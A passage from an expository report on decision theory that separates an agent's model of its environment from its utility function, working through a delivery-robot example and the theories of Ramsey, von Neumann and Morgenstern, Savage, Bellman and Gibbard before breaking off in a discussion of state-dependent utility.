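# Utility functions and environment rules in agent design

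## The rules of an environment and the values of an agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. An agent here is anything that picks among actions, such as a person, a firm, a program or a robot. To choose well, it needs both an account of what follows from each action and a standard for ranking those outcomes. A chess player who knows how every piece moves but not which positions count as wins has no reason to prefer one legal move to another, while a player who wants to win but doesn't know how the pieces move can't tell which moves would help.

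This report calls the account of what follows from an action a rulebook, and the standard for judging the results a utility function. "Utility function" is the usual term, but "rulebook" is a convenience, because the fields that use the idea never settled on a word for it. Some writers speak of beliefs, others of the rules of the game, and engineers speak of a model, a transition function or just the environment. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out how to treat the rulebook and the utility function separately, and people who design artificial agents were still doing so in 2026. Part of the appeal is practical, because if the two really are separate, an engineer can correct a robot's map without changing its goals, or load the same map into a robot with different goals.

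### Definitions

A state s is a description of how things stand at one moment, detailed enough to fix the chances of what happens next. An action a is something the agent can do in that state. The rulebook is a function

P(s′ | s, a)

which gives, for every state s and action a, the probability that the next state is s′. For any one pair of s and a, these probabilities add up to 1. Nothing in the function is good or bad. That a wheel crushes a tulip with probability 1 is a fact about wheels and tulips.

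Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards, has nearly the same object. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) start from the field's usual model, the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a transition function, a reward function, a start state and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. They call everything except the reward function the environment. In their thought experiment, a designer, Alice, decides what she wants done and then writes a reward function to get a learning agent, Bob, to do it. The discount factor is harder to classify, because how much next week matters compared with today looks like a question of values. Abel and colleagues allow that Alice may choose it along with the rewards.

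A history h is the full sequence of states and actions that an agent goes through:

h = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

If the agent sees only part of each state, its observations go into the history too. A policy π is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it may meet. In the simplest case it maps states to actions, π(s) = a. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* has a more general version, which maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action. Given a start state, the rulebook and the policy together fix how likely each history is. For a history whose actions are the ones π picks, one multiplies along the steps:

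P(h | π) = P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × P(s_T | s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁)

Any history with an action that π would not pick has probability zero.

Nothing described so far gives an agent a reason to want one history rather than another. Outcomes and utilities provide that reason. An outcome is whatever the agent cares about for its own sake, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes as an object of non-instrumental preference. It might be the final state or the whole history. A utility function U assigns each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes that the agent values more. The function's domain is the kind of thing it scores, such as final states, whole histories, observations, or actions.

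The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | s, a) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o

In the expected utility sum, the probability P(o | s, a) comes from the environment's rules, and the utility it is multiplied by comes from the agent's utility function. For a whole policy, the sum runs over histories, and P(h | π) replaces P(o | s, a). The agent takes the action, or follows the policy, with the highest total. This choice needs justification, since the agent could instead guard against the worst case, for example. The best-known argument for it starts from axioms about consistent preference.

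Decision theorists have also long disagreed about what "the probability of o given a" means. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected the agent to leave a second, open box alone. Leaving the open box is good evidence that the closed one is full, but does not cause it to be full. Evidential decision theorists let this evidence affect the probability, while causal decision theorists do not. The causal reading fits a rulebook better, because a rulebook describes what actions bring about. The two readings agree in the example below.

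### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot delivering a parcel reaches a fork, where it can cross a flower bed or take the road. In dry weather, it arrives on time with probability 0.9 if it crosses the bed and 0.6 if it takes the road. Rain turns the bed to mud, which lowers the first probability to 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged. Crossing the bed always damages the flowers, and taking the road never does. These are all the rules of this environment. The starting state is the robot's position at the fork and the weather, which the robot can see. The outcome is a one-step history made up of the starting state, the route taken, and the final state.

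We can compare three utility functions. U1 gives 10 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. U2 is the same but subtracts 5 if the flowers are damaged. U3 gives 1 for taking the road and 0 otherwise, whatever happens to the parcel. Under U1 in dry weather, the cut has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and the road has 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The other entries are calculated the same way.

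| Weather | Action | Chance of arriving on time | Expected U1 | Expected U2 | Expected U3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Cut | 0.9 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Dry | Road | 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Rain | Cut | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | Road | 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

A robot with U1 cuts across the bed when it is dry (9 for the bed against 6 for the road) and takes the road when it rains (5 against 6). The rain changes the facts but not the robot's values. If the weather stays dry but U2 replaces U1, the robot takes the road (4 against 6), even though every probability is the same as before.

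U3 is an odd case. Its score depends only on the action, so it comes out of the sum as a common factor:

EU3(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × U3(a) = U3(a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) = U3(a)

The probabilities add up to 1, so they drop out of the calculation. A robot with U3 takes the road in dry weather, in rain, and with the bridge down. This depends on U3 scoring the choice of the road rather than the time the wheels spend on tarmac. A robot that chooses the road might slip on ice and end up among the tulips, so if its utility function scored time on tarmac, the robot would need the rulebook to decide.

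An agent's choices depend on the sizes of its utilities as well as their order. U2 scores the four possible endings as 10 (on time, flowers intact), 5 (on time, flowers damaged), 0 (late, intact) and −5 (late, damaged). Reducing the penalty for damage from 5 to 2 changes the scores to 10, 8, 0 and −2. The order is the same, but in dry weather the cut now has the higher expected utility, 7 against 6, as it does for any penalty below 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If being dry but encumbered scores 5, being wet 0, and being dry and free 10, the walker should take the umbrella (5 against 4). With scores of 4, 2 and 8, in the same order, the walker should leave it at home (4.4 against 4). The only changes to the scores that never affect a choice are adding a constant to every utility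 and multiplying them all by a positive number.

The word "state" also has a different meaning in the umbrella example, which can confuse people. In that tradition, a state is something outside the agent's control that helps to settle the outcome, such as the weather, whereas a state in P(s′ | s, a) is the entire situation, including the robot's position. It is easy to translate between the two. Suppose the robot cannot see the sky and gives rain a probability q. Under U1, the cut is then worth 9(1 − q) + 5q = 9 − 4q and the road is worth 6, so the robot should take the cut if the chance of rain is below three in four.

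### One choice, several explanations

Suppose an onlooker watches the robot take the road on a dry morning and wants to know why. The robot might have U2 and an accurate rulebook, U3 and any rulebook at all, or U1 and a mistaken rulebook in which the cut works only half the time even on dry ground. A single choice fits all of these pairs because it depends on both the utility function and the rulebook, and the onlooker has observed neither.

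Further observation helps only partly. All three robots take the road in rain, so a wet day does not distinguish them. If roadworks cut the road's chance of an on-time arrival to 0.3 on a dry day, and all three robots know it, the robot with U2 switches to the flower bed (4 against 3) while the robot with U3 stays on the road. But the robot with U1 and the mistaken rulebook also switches (5 against 3), so an onlooker who sees a robot switch still cannot tell whether the cause is a concern for flowers or a false belief about mud. An engineer who can read the robot's two functions can tell, provided that somebody wrote them down separately.

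### Rules that describe and rules that prescribe

A "rule" can describe how an environment works or prescribe what an agent should do. "A vehicle that crosses the flower bed has a one in five chance of a fine" describes how the town works, so it is true or false and belongs in the rulebook. "Do not cross the flower bed" tells drivers what to do, and a driver who crosses anyway disobeys it without proving it false.

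Suppose the town bans the cut, and the robot's designer records the ban only as a fact about fines. U1 takes no account of money, so the fine would make no difference unless the designer extended the function. Suppose the designer does so, subtracting 3 for a fine. With a one-in-five chance of being fined, the cut in dry weather is worth 9 − 0.2 × 3 = 8.4, against 6 for the road, so the robot still cuts. Even if a warden were always on duty, the cut would be worth 9 − 3 = 6, which only ties with the road. If the chance stayed at one in five, the function would have to subtract more than 15 for a fine before the robot took the road. The robot is maximising the function its designer gave it, which counts being fined as bad but not breaking the ban.

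If the designer wants the robot to obey, she has to make the ban affect its choice directly, either by putting a penalty for crossing in the utility function or by removing the cut from the list of available actions. Unlike a fine, a penalty on the act itself applies whether or not anyone is watching, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh it. The 5 points that U2 subtracts for damage are enough to keep the robot on the road when arriving on time is worth 10. If the robot is carrying urgent medicine and arriving on time is worth 20, it takes the cut again in dry weather (18 − 5 = 13, against 12 for the road).

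Real traffic law shows up on both sides of the line. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig specify an automated taxi, and they list keeping violations of traffic law to a minimum among the things the taxi should achieve, next to safety, speed, comfort and profit. Police cars appear elsewhere, in the description of the roads, and the taxi gets a speedometer partly so that it can avoid speeding tickets. The law is thus a value for the taxi and also, through the tickets, a fact about its surroundings. (Their phrase for the whole specification, "task environment", covers the performance measure as well as the surroundings, a bundling that Russell had already used with Devika Subramanian in 1995.)

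### The other "rulebook"

In work on automated driving, "rulebook" is a technical term with nearly the opposite meaning. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. In the paper, a rule is a function that takes a complete course of events on the road and returns a number for how badly it violates some requirement, with zero for full compliance. The rule for a 45 km/h speed limit might return the length of time the car spent above 45. Rules can also cover comfort and route length. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranking rule that it violates less. So a car that cannot stop in time will cross a double white line to miss an obstacle, because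 the rule against collisions outranks the rule about lines.

All of that ranks outcomes, so it is a statement of values in the sense used above. It also guarantees that the robot will follow the rule whatever the odds, which a finite penalty could not. If the delivery robot has a rule against damaging flowers ranked above a rule against lateness, every outcome of taking the road is better than every outcome of taking the cut, so the robot with the medicine stays on the road. It would do so even if the road gave it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving on time, which may be stricter than its owner wanted.

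A later extension softens this and also brings in probabilities. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, adds a separate model of how the surroundings respond to what the car does; a pedestrian, for instance, is more likely to step out if the car slows near a crossing. Each rule then has an uncertain degree of violation. A risk measure ρ boils the uncertainty down to one number (the average, the worst case, or the average over the worst few per cent of cases), and only the excess over a tolerance γ counts:

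excess risk = max(ρ − γ, 0)

In the robot example with dry weather, lateness is the top rule, flowers are second, and the measure of risk is the probability of being late. That probability is 0.1 if the robot cuts through the flowers and 0.4 if it takes the road. With a tolerance of 0.4, both routes have an excess of zero, so the robot applies the flower rule and takes the road. With a tolerance of 0.3, the road has an excess of 0.1, so the robot cuts through the flowers.

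In that design, the model of how the surroundings respond is the rulebook as defined earlier, and what Wongpiromsarn calls a rulebook serves roughly as a utility function. It differs from one because its priorities can leave two courses of events unranked, with neither better and the two not equal, and a single number for each cannot express that. Recent work on driving uses the term in Wongpiromsarn's sense. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a rulebook as a hierarchy of rules, and Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, uses one to choose among whole policies for merging onto a highway, with avoiding collisions ranked above keeping a three-second gap.

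### Three senses of "agnostic to consequences"

Calling a utility "agnostic to consequences" can mean any of three things. Neutrality about outcomes is a feature of utility theory, which sets no limit on what may count as an outcome, so punctuality, tulips and the mere fact of having taken the road can all count. A consequence-agnostic utility is a particular utility function, such as U3, that ranks the available actions in the same order whatever results the rulebook gives them. Consequence invariance is a property of a training process in which no training signal depends on the downstream effects of the system's outputs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires this property for the system it proposes.

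A consequence-invariant predictor, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, should still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Suppose a program supplies the delivery robot with its forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6. Its training can be consequence-invariant if it scores the forecasts against a fixed record of past trips, but not if it gives the program credit whenever its forecasts lead robots to spare the flowers, however accurate those forecasts are.

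## Beliefs, values and rules of the game as separate inputs, 1926 to 1973

The onlooker who watched the delivery robot take the road couldn't tell whether it cared about the flowers or wrongly believed there was mud. Frank Ramsey faced the same difficulty with people in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He wanted to measure how strongly a person believes something by looking at her choices. A bet doesn't measure belief alone, because the amount she will stake on rain also depends on how much she values the money.

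Economists offered little help with the value side. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that ordinalist economists wanted to give up the idea that utility is a numerical quantity. They thought that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences, not how much more the person prefers one thing to another. If that were true, nobody could calculate an expected utility, because there would be no numerical utilities to multiply by the probabilities. Ramsey replied that choices made under uncertainty reveal more than an order.

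### Ramsey's method

Ramsey began by looking for a proposition that the person doesn't care about in itself. He called a proposition ethically neutral if the person always values two possible worlds equally when they differ only in whether it is true. For most people, "this coin will land heads" is ethically neutral.

He then needed to know that she believes the proposition, p, to degree one half. Suppose she prefers outcome x to outcome y. Offer her a choice between "x if p, y otherwise" and "y if p, x otherwise". If she is indifferent, the two offers have equal expected utility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* derives her degree of belief from that:

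P(p)U(x) + (1 − P(p))U(y) = P(p)U(y) + (1 − P(p))U(x)

(2P(p) − 1)(U(x) − U(y)) = 0

She prefers x to y, so U(x) − U(y) is not zero, and P(p) must be 1/2. This result doesn't depend on knowing the size of U(x) or U(y), so the method avoids the circularity that undermines ordinary bets. But it does rely on neutrality. If she liked heads for its own sake, "x if heads" would be worth slightly more to her than x, and the equation would be wrong.

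The coin can now measure values. If she is indifferent between "a if heads, d if tails" and "b if heads, c if tails", then U(a) + U(d) = U(b) + U(c), so the gap in value between a and b equals the gap between c and d. Enough such comparisons give a scale like a thermometer's, where the zero and the size of a degree are arbitrary but the relative sizes of the gaps are not.

Anna is planning a day off. She likes the sea best and staying at home least, so we can set U(sea) = 10 and U(home) = 0. She is indifferent between the museum for certain and a coin toss between the sea and home, so U(museum) = 5. She is also indifferent between the hills for certain and a coin toss between the sea and the museum, so U(hills) = 7.5.

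With her values in place, we can measure a belief that has nothing to do with coins. Let q be the proposition that the town's castle is older than its cathedral. Anna turns out to be indifferent between the hills for certain and an offer of "the sea if q, home otherwise". So

7.5 = P(q) × 10 + (1 − P(q)) × 0

and P(q) = 0.75. The choice of castle and cathedral keeps things simple, because their ages make no difference to a day at the beach. If q were about rain, we would have to spell out the prizes in more detail, since a wet day by the sea is probably not worth 10.

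Philosophers have often questioned the assumption that ethically neutral propositions exist. The calculation also assumes that Anna maximises expected utility, and if she doesn't, it is unclear what 0.75 measures. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 note published after his death, Ramsey dropped his earlier psychological reading of degrees of belief and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

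### Von Neumann and Morgenstern: utility with given probabilities

The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered Ramsey's idea in a simpler form and published it with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The book starts from the economist's old problem of describing exactly how an individual tries to get the most utility. Its version is simpler because it doesn't have to measure beliefs. The agent chooses among lotteries, and HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* defines a lottery as a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each.

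The theorem rests on four axioms about the agent's preferences between lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: for any L and M, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the agent's ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
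- Independence: L is at least as good as M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every probability p above zero.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, such that the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for L as for M. Conversely, anyone who maximises the expected value of such a function satisfies the axioms. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so any other function v whose expected value represents the same preferences has the form v = αu + β, with α greater than zero.

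The utilities come from the preferences of the delivery robot's owner. Suppose she ranks the four endings from best to worst as on time with the flowers intact, on time with them damaged, late with them intact, and late with them damaged. The best ending gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, some mixture of those two is as good to her as arriving on time with damaged flowers. If that mixture has a 2/3 chance of the best ending, then "on time, damaged" has a utility of 2/3. Suppose the same method gives "late, intact" a utility of 1/3.

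By independence, she can replace each ending in a lottery with its equivalent mixture. Every lottery then reduces to a single chance of the best ending, and she prefers the lottery with the greater chance. In dry weather, the cut across the flower bed is worth 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6, and the road is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.73. She therefore wants the robot to take the road, which also scored higher under U2 in the earlier example. Her function is U2 with 5 added and the total divided by 15.

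Since that rescaling changes no choice, the ratio of two utilities has no fixed meaning. The best ending is worth twice as much as arriving on time with damaged flowers on the U2 scale (10 against 5), but only one and a half times as much on the new scale. The sum of two people's utilities has no fixed meaning either, because we could multiply one person's numbers by a thousand without misdescribing her preferences.

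Anyone who thinks a rational agent need not maximise expected utility has to reject at least one of the axioms. Most rival theories weaken independence, which people also violate in experiments. But even someone who accepts all four axioms gets only half of what Ramsey wanted, because the theorem supplies a utility function for an agent that already has a rulebook. In the example, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 were part of the description of the options. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) observe in *Savage for dummies and experts* that von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed all probabilities were available.

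### Savage: beliefs and values from one set of choices

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, wanted to derive the probabilities as well. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) builds the theory from states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an event is a set of states. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function f that assigns a consequence f(s) to each state s.

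Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The table lists Savage's acts and consequences, with made-up utilities in brackets.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet (10) | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (7) |
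| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed (7.5) | Five-egg omelet (8) |

If the cook thinks the egg is good with probability p, the bowl is worth 10p, the saucer is worth 9p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + 2p, and throwing the egg away is worth 7.5p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 0.5p. So the cook should throw the egg away if p is below 0.4, use the saucer if p is between 0.4 and 0.875, and use the bowl if p is above 0.875.

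There is no chance inside the table itself, since each act has exactly one consequence in each state. One might object that the cook may not know whether a rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. Savage's answer is to use four states instead of two, pairing each condition of the egg with each answer to the culinary question. Every doubt about how the world works then becomes a doubt about which state is the true one. The rulebook comes from combining the table with the probabilities of the states:

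P(c | f) = Σ P(s), summed over the states s in which f(s) = c

Savage looked for conditions on a person's preferences between acts that would guarantee both a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence. His first postulate, P1, is that the person can rank all acts consistently. Separating belief from value depends on the next three postulates.

Savage's postulate P2 is his formal replacement for the sure-thing principle. In his example of the principle, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was, so he should buy without waiting to find out. Savage considered this principle loose because it uses undefined ideas about what a person knows. Under P2, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event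 B, the preference between them depends only on their consequences inside B.

If the gas might be off, in which case the cook eats bread whatever happened to the egg, the table gains a third column with "bread" in every row. By P2, changing that entry to breakfast at a restaurant in every row can't affect the choice between the bowl and the saucer. Expected utility has this property because a shared column adds the same amount to every row's total. P2 also gives a meaning to "the bowl is better than the saucer, given that the gas is on". Without P2, that comparison could depend on what the cook eats when the gas is off.

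P3 is about values. Savage defines a preference between two consequences as a preference between two constant acts, each of which has the same consequence in every state. P3 requires that learning that an event has occurred never reverses such a preference, creates a new one, or reduces one to indifference, unless the person treats the event as virtually impossible. Her ranking of consequences therefore doesn't depend on which state obtains.

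P3 seems to have easy counterexamples. A person on her way to a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, and she prefers the bathing suit until she learns that the picnic is nowhere near water. Savage replies that consequences, in his sense, are things like a refreshing swim with friends or "sitting on a shadeless beach twiddling a brand-new tennis racket", not owning a bathing suit. He thinks the reversal disappears when consequences are described this fully. His reply preserves P3 but makes it depend on how one describes consequences, which philosophers and economists went on to disagree about.

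P4 is the corresponding postulate for beliefs. Savage imagines someone holding a brown egg and a white egg, who will win a dollar if she picks one and it turns out to be good. She gets two fresh eggs in exchange either way, so she has no stake in the eggs themselves. If she picks the brown egg, she considers it more probable that the brown one is good. P4 requires her to pick the same egg when the prize is a penny, a cake, or anything else she would rather have than not. Savage concedes that someone might not bother to think carefully for a penny, and he sets this aside by pretending that thinking takes no effort. Without P4, she could pick the brown egg for money and the white egg for cake, and "more probable" would have no meaning apart from a particular prize. Abdellaoui and Wakker call the postulate "independence of beliefs from tastes".

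P5 only requires that the person prefers something to something else. P6 is more technical. It allows finer and finer divisions of the world, which make it possible to turn a ranking of events into numbers. Savage defends it by suggesting that you could toss a coin often enough to make each sequence of heads and tails negligible. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 possible sequences. If Anna would rather bet on the egg being good than on any set of 819 sequences, but would rather bet on any set of 820 than on the egg, her probability for a good egg lies between 819/1,024 and 820/1,024, or about 0.8. More tosses narrow the range towards a single number, which is her probability.

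Once every event has a probability, each act is also a lottery, so Savage could then find the utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. Ramsey had measured values first, using a single even chance, and then beliefs. Savage measured beliefs first, which required infinitely many states. Abdellaoui and Wakker think his step through lotteries was unnecessary. They replace P6 with weaker conditions that some finite sets of states can satisfy, such as n equally likely states with two possible prizes, and they derive the probabilities and utilities more directly. Their result is otherwise the same as Savage's. There is one probability measure, and a utility function unique up to its zero and unit, such that the person prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

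Savage thought that two reasonable people with the same tastes and the same information might still assign different probabilities and act differently. He wanted the postulates mainly to check his own decisions for consistency. His rules therefore belong to the agent and may describe the world poorly.

P3 and P4 are also weaker than they appear. P3 keeps the order of the consequences the same in every state, but the strength of a preference could still vary from state to state. This is one reason to doubt that Savage's probabilities represent beliefs, and Karni (2018) doubts it in *Savage's Subjective Expected Utility Model*. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory dropped the division into states, acts and consequences.

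### Bellman's Markov decision process

Savage counted a whole plan as one act. For a cook, "Break the egg into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" is a single option, and in principle a person could choose a policy for her entire life in a single decision. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" as practical advice, and thought that even planning a picnic or playing chess this way was beyond human powers. He suggested applying the theory to small, artificially limited problems.

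Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation in California, was meanwhile working on what Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, calls multi-stage decision processes, in which someone has to make decisions at several points while the state of a system changes. He found a way to build the best plan one stage at a time, starting from the end. The version in Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, is the ancestor of the model that Abel and colleagues use for their agent Bob. Its central equation is

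f_N(i) = max over q of [ b_i(q) + Σ a_ij(q) × f_N₋₁(j) ], summed over the states j

with f₀(i) = c_i. Here i is the present state, q is a decision, and N is the number of stages left.

| Term | Meaning | Rules or values |
|---|---|---|
| a_ij(q) | Probability of moving from state i to state j after decision q | Rules |
| b_i(q) | Immediate return from decision q in state i | Values |
| c_i | Worth of finishing in state i | Values |
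| f_N(i) | Highest expected total return from state i with N stages left | Both |

Suppose a machine is either sound or worn. Running a sound machine earns 10 a day, and the machine stays sound with probability 0.8. Running a worn machine earns 4 a day, and it stays worn. Repairing a worn machine costs 3, earns nothing that day, and leaves it sound the next day. The machine's state has no value after the last day, so every c_i is zero.

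With one day left, a sound machine is worth 10 and a worn one 4, since a repair would come too late to help. With two days left, the sound machine is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 18.8. Running the worn one is worth 4 + 4 = 8 and repairing it is worth −3 + 10 = 7, so the owner should still run it. With three days left, running the worn machine is worth 4 + 8 = 12 and repairing it is worth −3 + 18.8 = 15.8, so she should repair it. If only the a terms changed, so that a repair worked half the time, repairing with three days left would be worth −3 + 0.5 × 18.8 + 0.5 × 8 = 10.4, and she would go back to running the worn machine.

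Bellman's own example is a more elaborate machine with several hidden sources of failure. The state records how many items the machine has produced since the last inspection of each source, and the owner wants to minimise cost, so "min" replaces "max". The example also shows that the separation is not quite complete. One of the costs is that of a breakdown, which happens only with some probability. If b_i(q) is the expected cost of running the machine for one more stage, it already includes that probability. An engineer who learned that breakdowns were rarer than she had thought would have to correct b as well as a. She can avoid this by letting the return depend on the next state too, and taking the average separately.

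The equation has no discount factor. Bellman proved that, under certain conditions on a and b, the total eventually grows in proportion to N, at a rate that doesn't depend on the starting state. In the example of the sound and worn machine (with reliable repairs), each extra day eventually adds about 7.83. Adding up returns stage by stage is itself an assumption about values. For example, it rules out caring whether the good days come in a row, unless the state records that.

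Howard (2002) recalls an early commercial use of these calculations, for a catalogue business when computers still ran on vacuum tubes. The best policy took account of the effect on future states, so it differed from the one with the highest expected immediate return. It was predicted to raise profit by a few per cent, or several million dollars a year. The firm tested the new policy on a closely monitored group of customers and extended it to everyone after the results supported it.

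### Gibbard's game forms

Bellman's machine has no preferences, but in many situations the outcome depends on other people who do. Game theory usually describes such a situation with a table of payoffs, one for each player in each cell, and a payoff already combines what happens with how much the player likes it. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, pulled the two apart. A game form is a game without utilities attached to the outcomes. In symbols it is a function g that takes a strategy for each player and returns an outcome:

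o = g(a₁, a₂, …, a_n)

In *Power in Game Forms*, Miller (2007) credits Gibbard with explicitly introducing the concept of a game form, and argues that game forms are the right way to represent voting procedures and constitutions, which stay the same when voters change their minds.

Gibbard needed the idea because he wanted to prove a result about voting rules that held whatever the voters wanted. A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well for a player as any alternative, no matter what the others do. If a voting rule always gave every voter a dominant strategy, nobody would need to guess how others would vote. Gibbard proved that, when chance plays no role, a game form with three or more possible outcomes can guarantee this for all possible utilities only if it has a dictator, meaning one player who can bring about any of the outcomes alone.

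Every non-dictatorial voting scheme with at least three possible outcomes is open to manipulation, which happens when a voter gets a result she prefers by misrepresenting her preferences. Suppose the candidate with the most votes wins, ties go to Blue, and everyone except one voter has voted, leaving Red and Blue on ten votes each and Green on three. The last voter likes Green best and Blue least. If she votes for Green, Blue wins, so she votes for Red. Her neighbour, who does like Red best, cast the same ballot. Vlek points out in *Allan Gibbard* that we can't call a vote manipulation unless we know the voter's honest preferences, which we can't learn from studying the voting rules.

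The prisoner's dilemma shows the same separation clearly. Two prisoners, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate with the other by keeping quiet or to defect by giving evidence. Each cell below lists the years in prison for A and then for B.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

The table is a game form because it lists outcomes, in years of prison, but not what the prisoners want. If A wants to minimise his own years, he should defect, since he gets 0 years instead of 1 if B cooperates, and 2 instead of 3 if B defects. The same is true for B, so two such prisoners serve 2 years each when they could have served 1 each by cooperating.

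If A wants to minimise the total number of years that the two of them serve, he should cooperate. The total is then 2 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 3 instead of 4 if B defects. Two prisoners with this aim have no dilemma at all, although the prosecutor has offered them exactly the same terms. (The totals add years, which are the same for everyone, so they avoid the trouble with adding two people's utilities.)

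Suppose A minimises his own years in prison plus w times B's. If B cooperates, A compares 1 + w for cooperating with 3w for defecting, and if B defects, he compares 3 with 2 + 2w. In both cases, A should switch from defecting to cooperating when w rises above one half. Some other aims leave A with no dominant strategy. If he wants the two sentences to be as equal as possible, he should do whatever B does, so he has to guess B's choice. Gibbard's theorem implies that at least one player must have a possible aim that leaves him with no dominant strategy, because this game form has four outcomes and no dictator.

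People often print the same table with utilities in the cells. It is then a mistake to argue that a kind prisoner would cooperate, because the utilities should already account for any kindness.

Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, later added chance by assigning a lottery over outcomes to each combination of strategies. Such a game form is a rulebook for several agents at once, P(o | a₁, …, a_n). Suppose the prosecutor breaks his promise to a lone defector half the time, so that the defector serves 3 years instead of going free. Against a cooperating partner, defecting now brings an expected 1.5 years, compared with 1 for cooperating, and a prisoner who minimises his own expected years no longer has a dominant strategy. But a prisoner who is desperate to go home today might assign utilities of 10, 4, 2 and 0 to serving 0, 1, 2 and 3 years. Against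 a cooperating partner, his expected utility is 5 if he defects and 4 if he cooperates, so defection still dominates.

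## When choices cannot separate beliefs from values, 1965 to 2020

In January 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Suppose the man, whom later writers call Mr Smith, thinks she is as likely to live as to die. A dollar is worth one unit to him if she lives but only half a unit if she dies, because he would enjoy what it buys less. Someone offers him a choice between $100 if she survives and $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The bet on survival is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and the bet on the coin is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 50 = 37.5, so he bets on survival. An onlooker who applied Savage's fourth postulate would wrongly conclude that he thinks survival is more likely than heads.

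The *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* was published in 1987 in a book by the economist Jacques Drèze. According to *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015), Savage's reply was similar to his reply to the bathing suit case. He argued that "$100" does not describe a consequence fully enough, and that Mr Smith is really choosing between consequences such as "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "$100 and the operation has failed".

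This reply requires Savage's theory, which relies on constant acts, to include an act that yields "$100 and the operation has succeeded" even in the states where the operation fails. Baccelli also objects that the reply would mean the value of money never depends on the state, although insurance economists work with such cases all the time. Savage himself didn't think he had disposed of the problem. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) quotes correspondence in which he calls it serious but is "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

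Economists call this problem state-dependent utility. Baccelli considers four versions of Mr Smith, who differ in how they would value money if an operation failed. All four would value x dollars at x if it succeeded.

| Mr Smith if his wife dies | Utility of x dollars | His real probability of failure | What Savage's method finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent ranking of events |
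| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Failure ranks below an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | Probability 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | Probability 1/3 |

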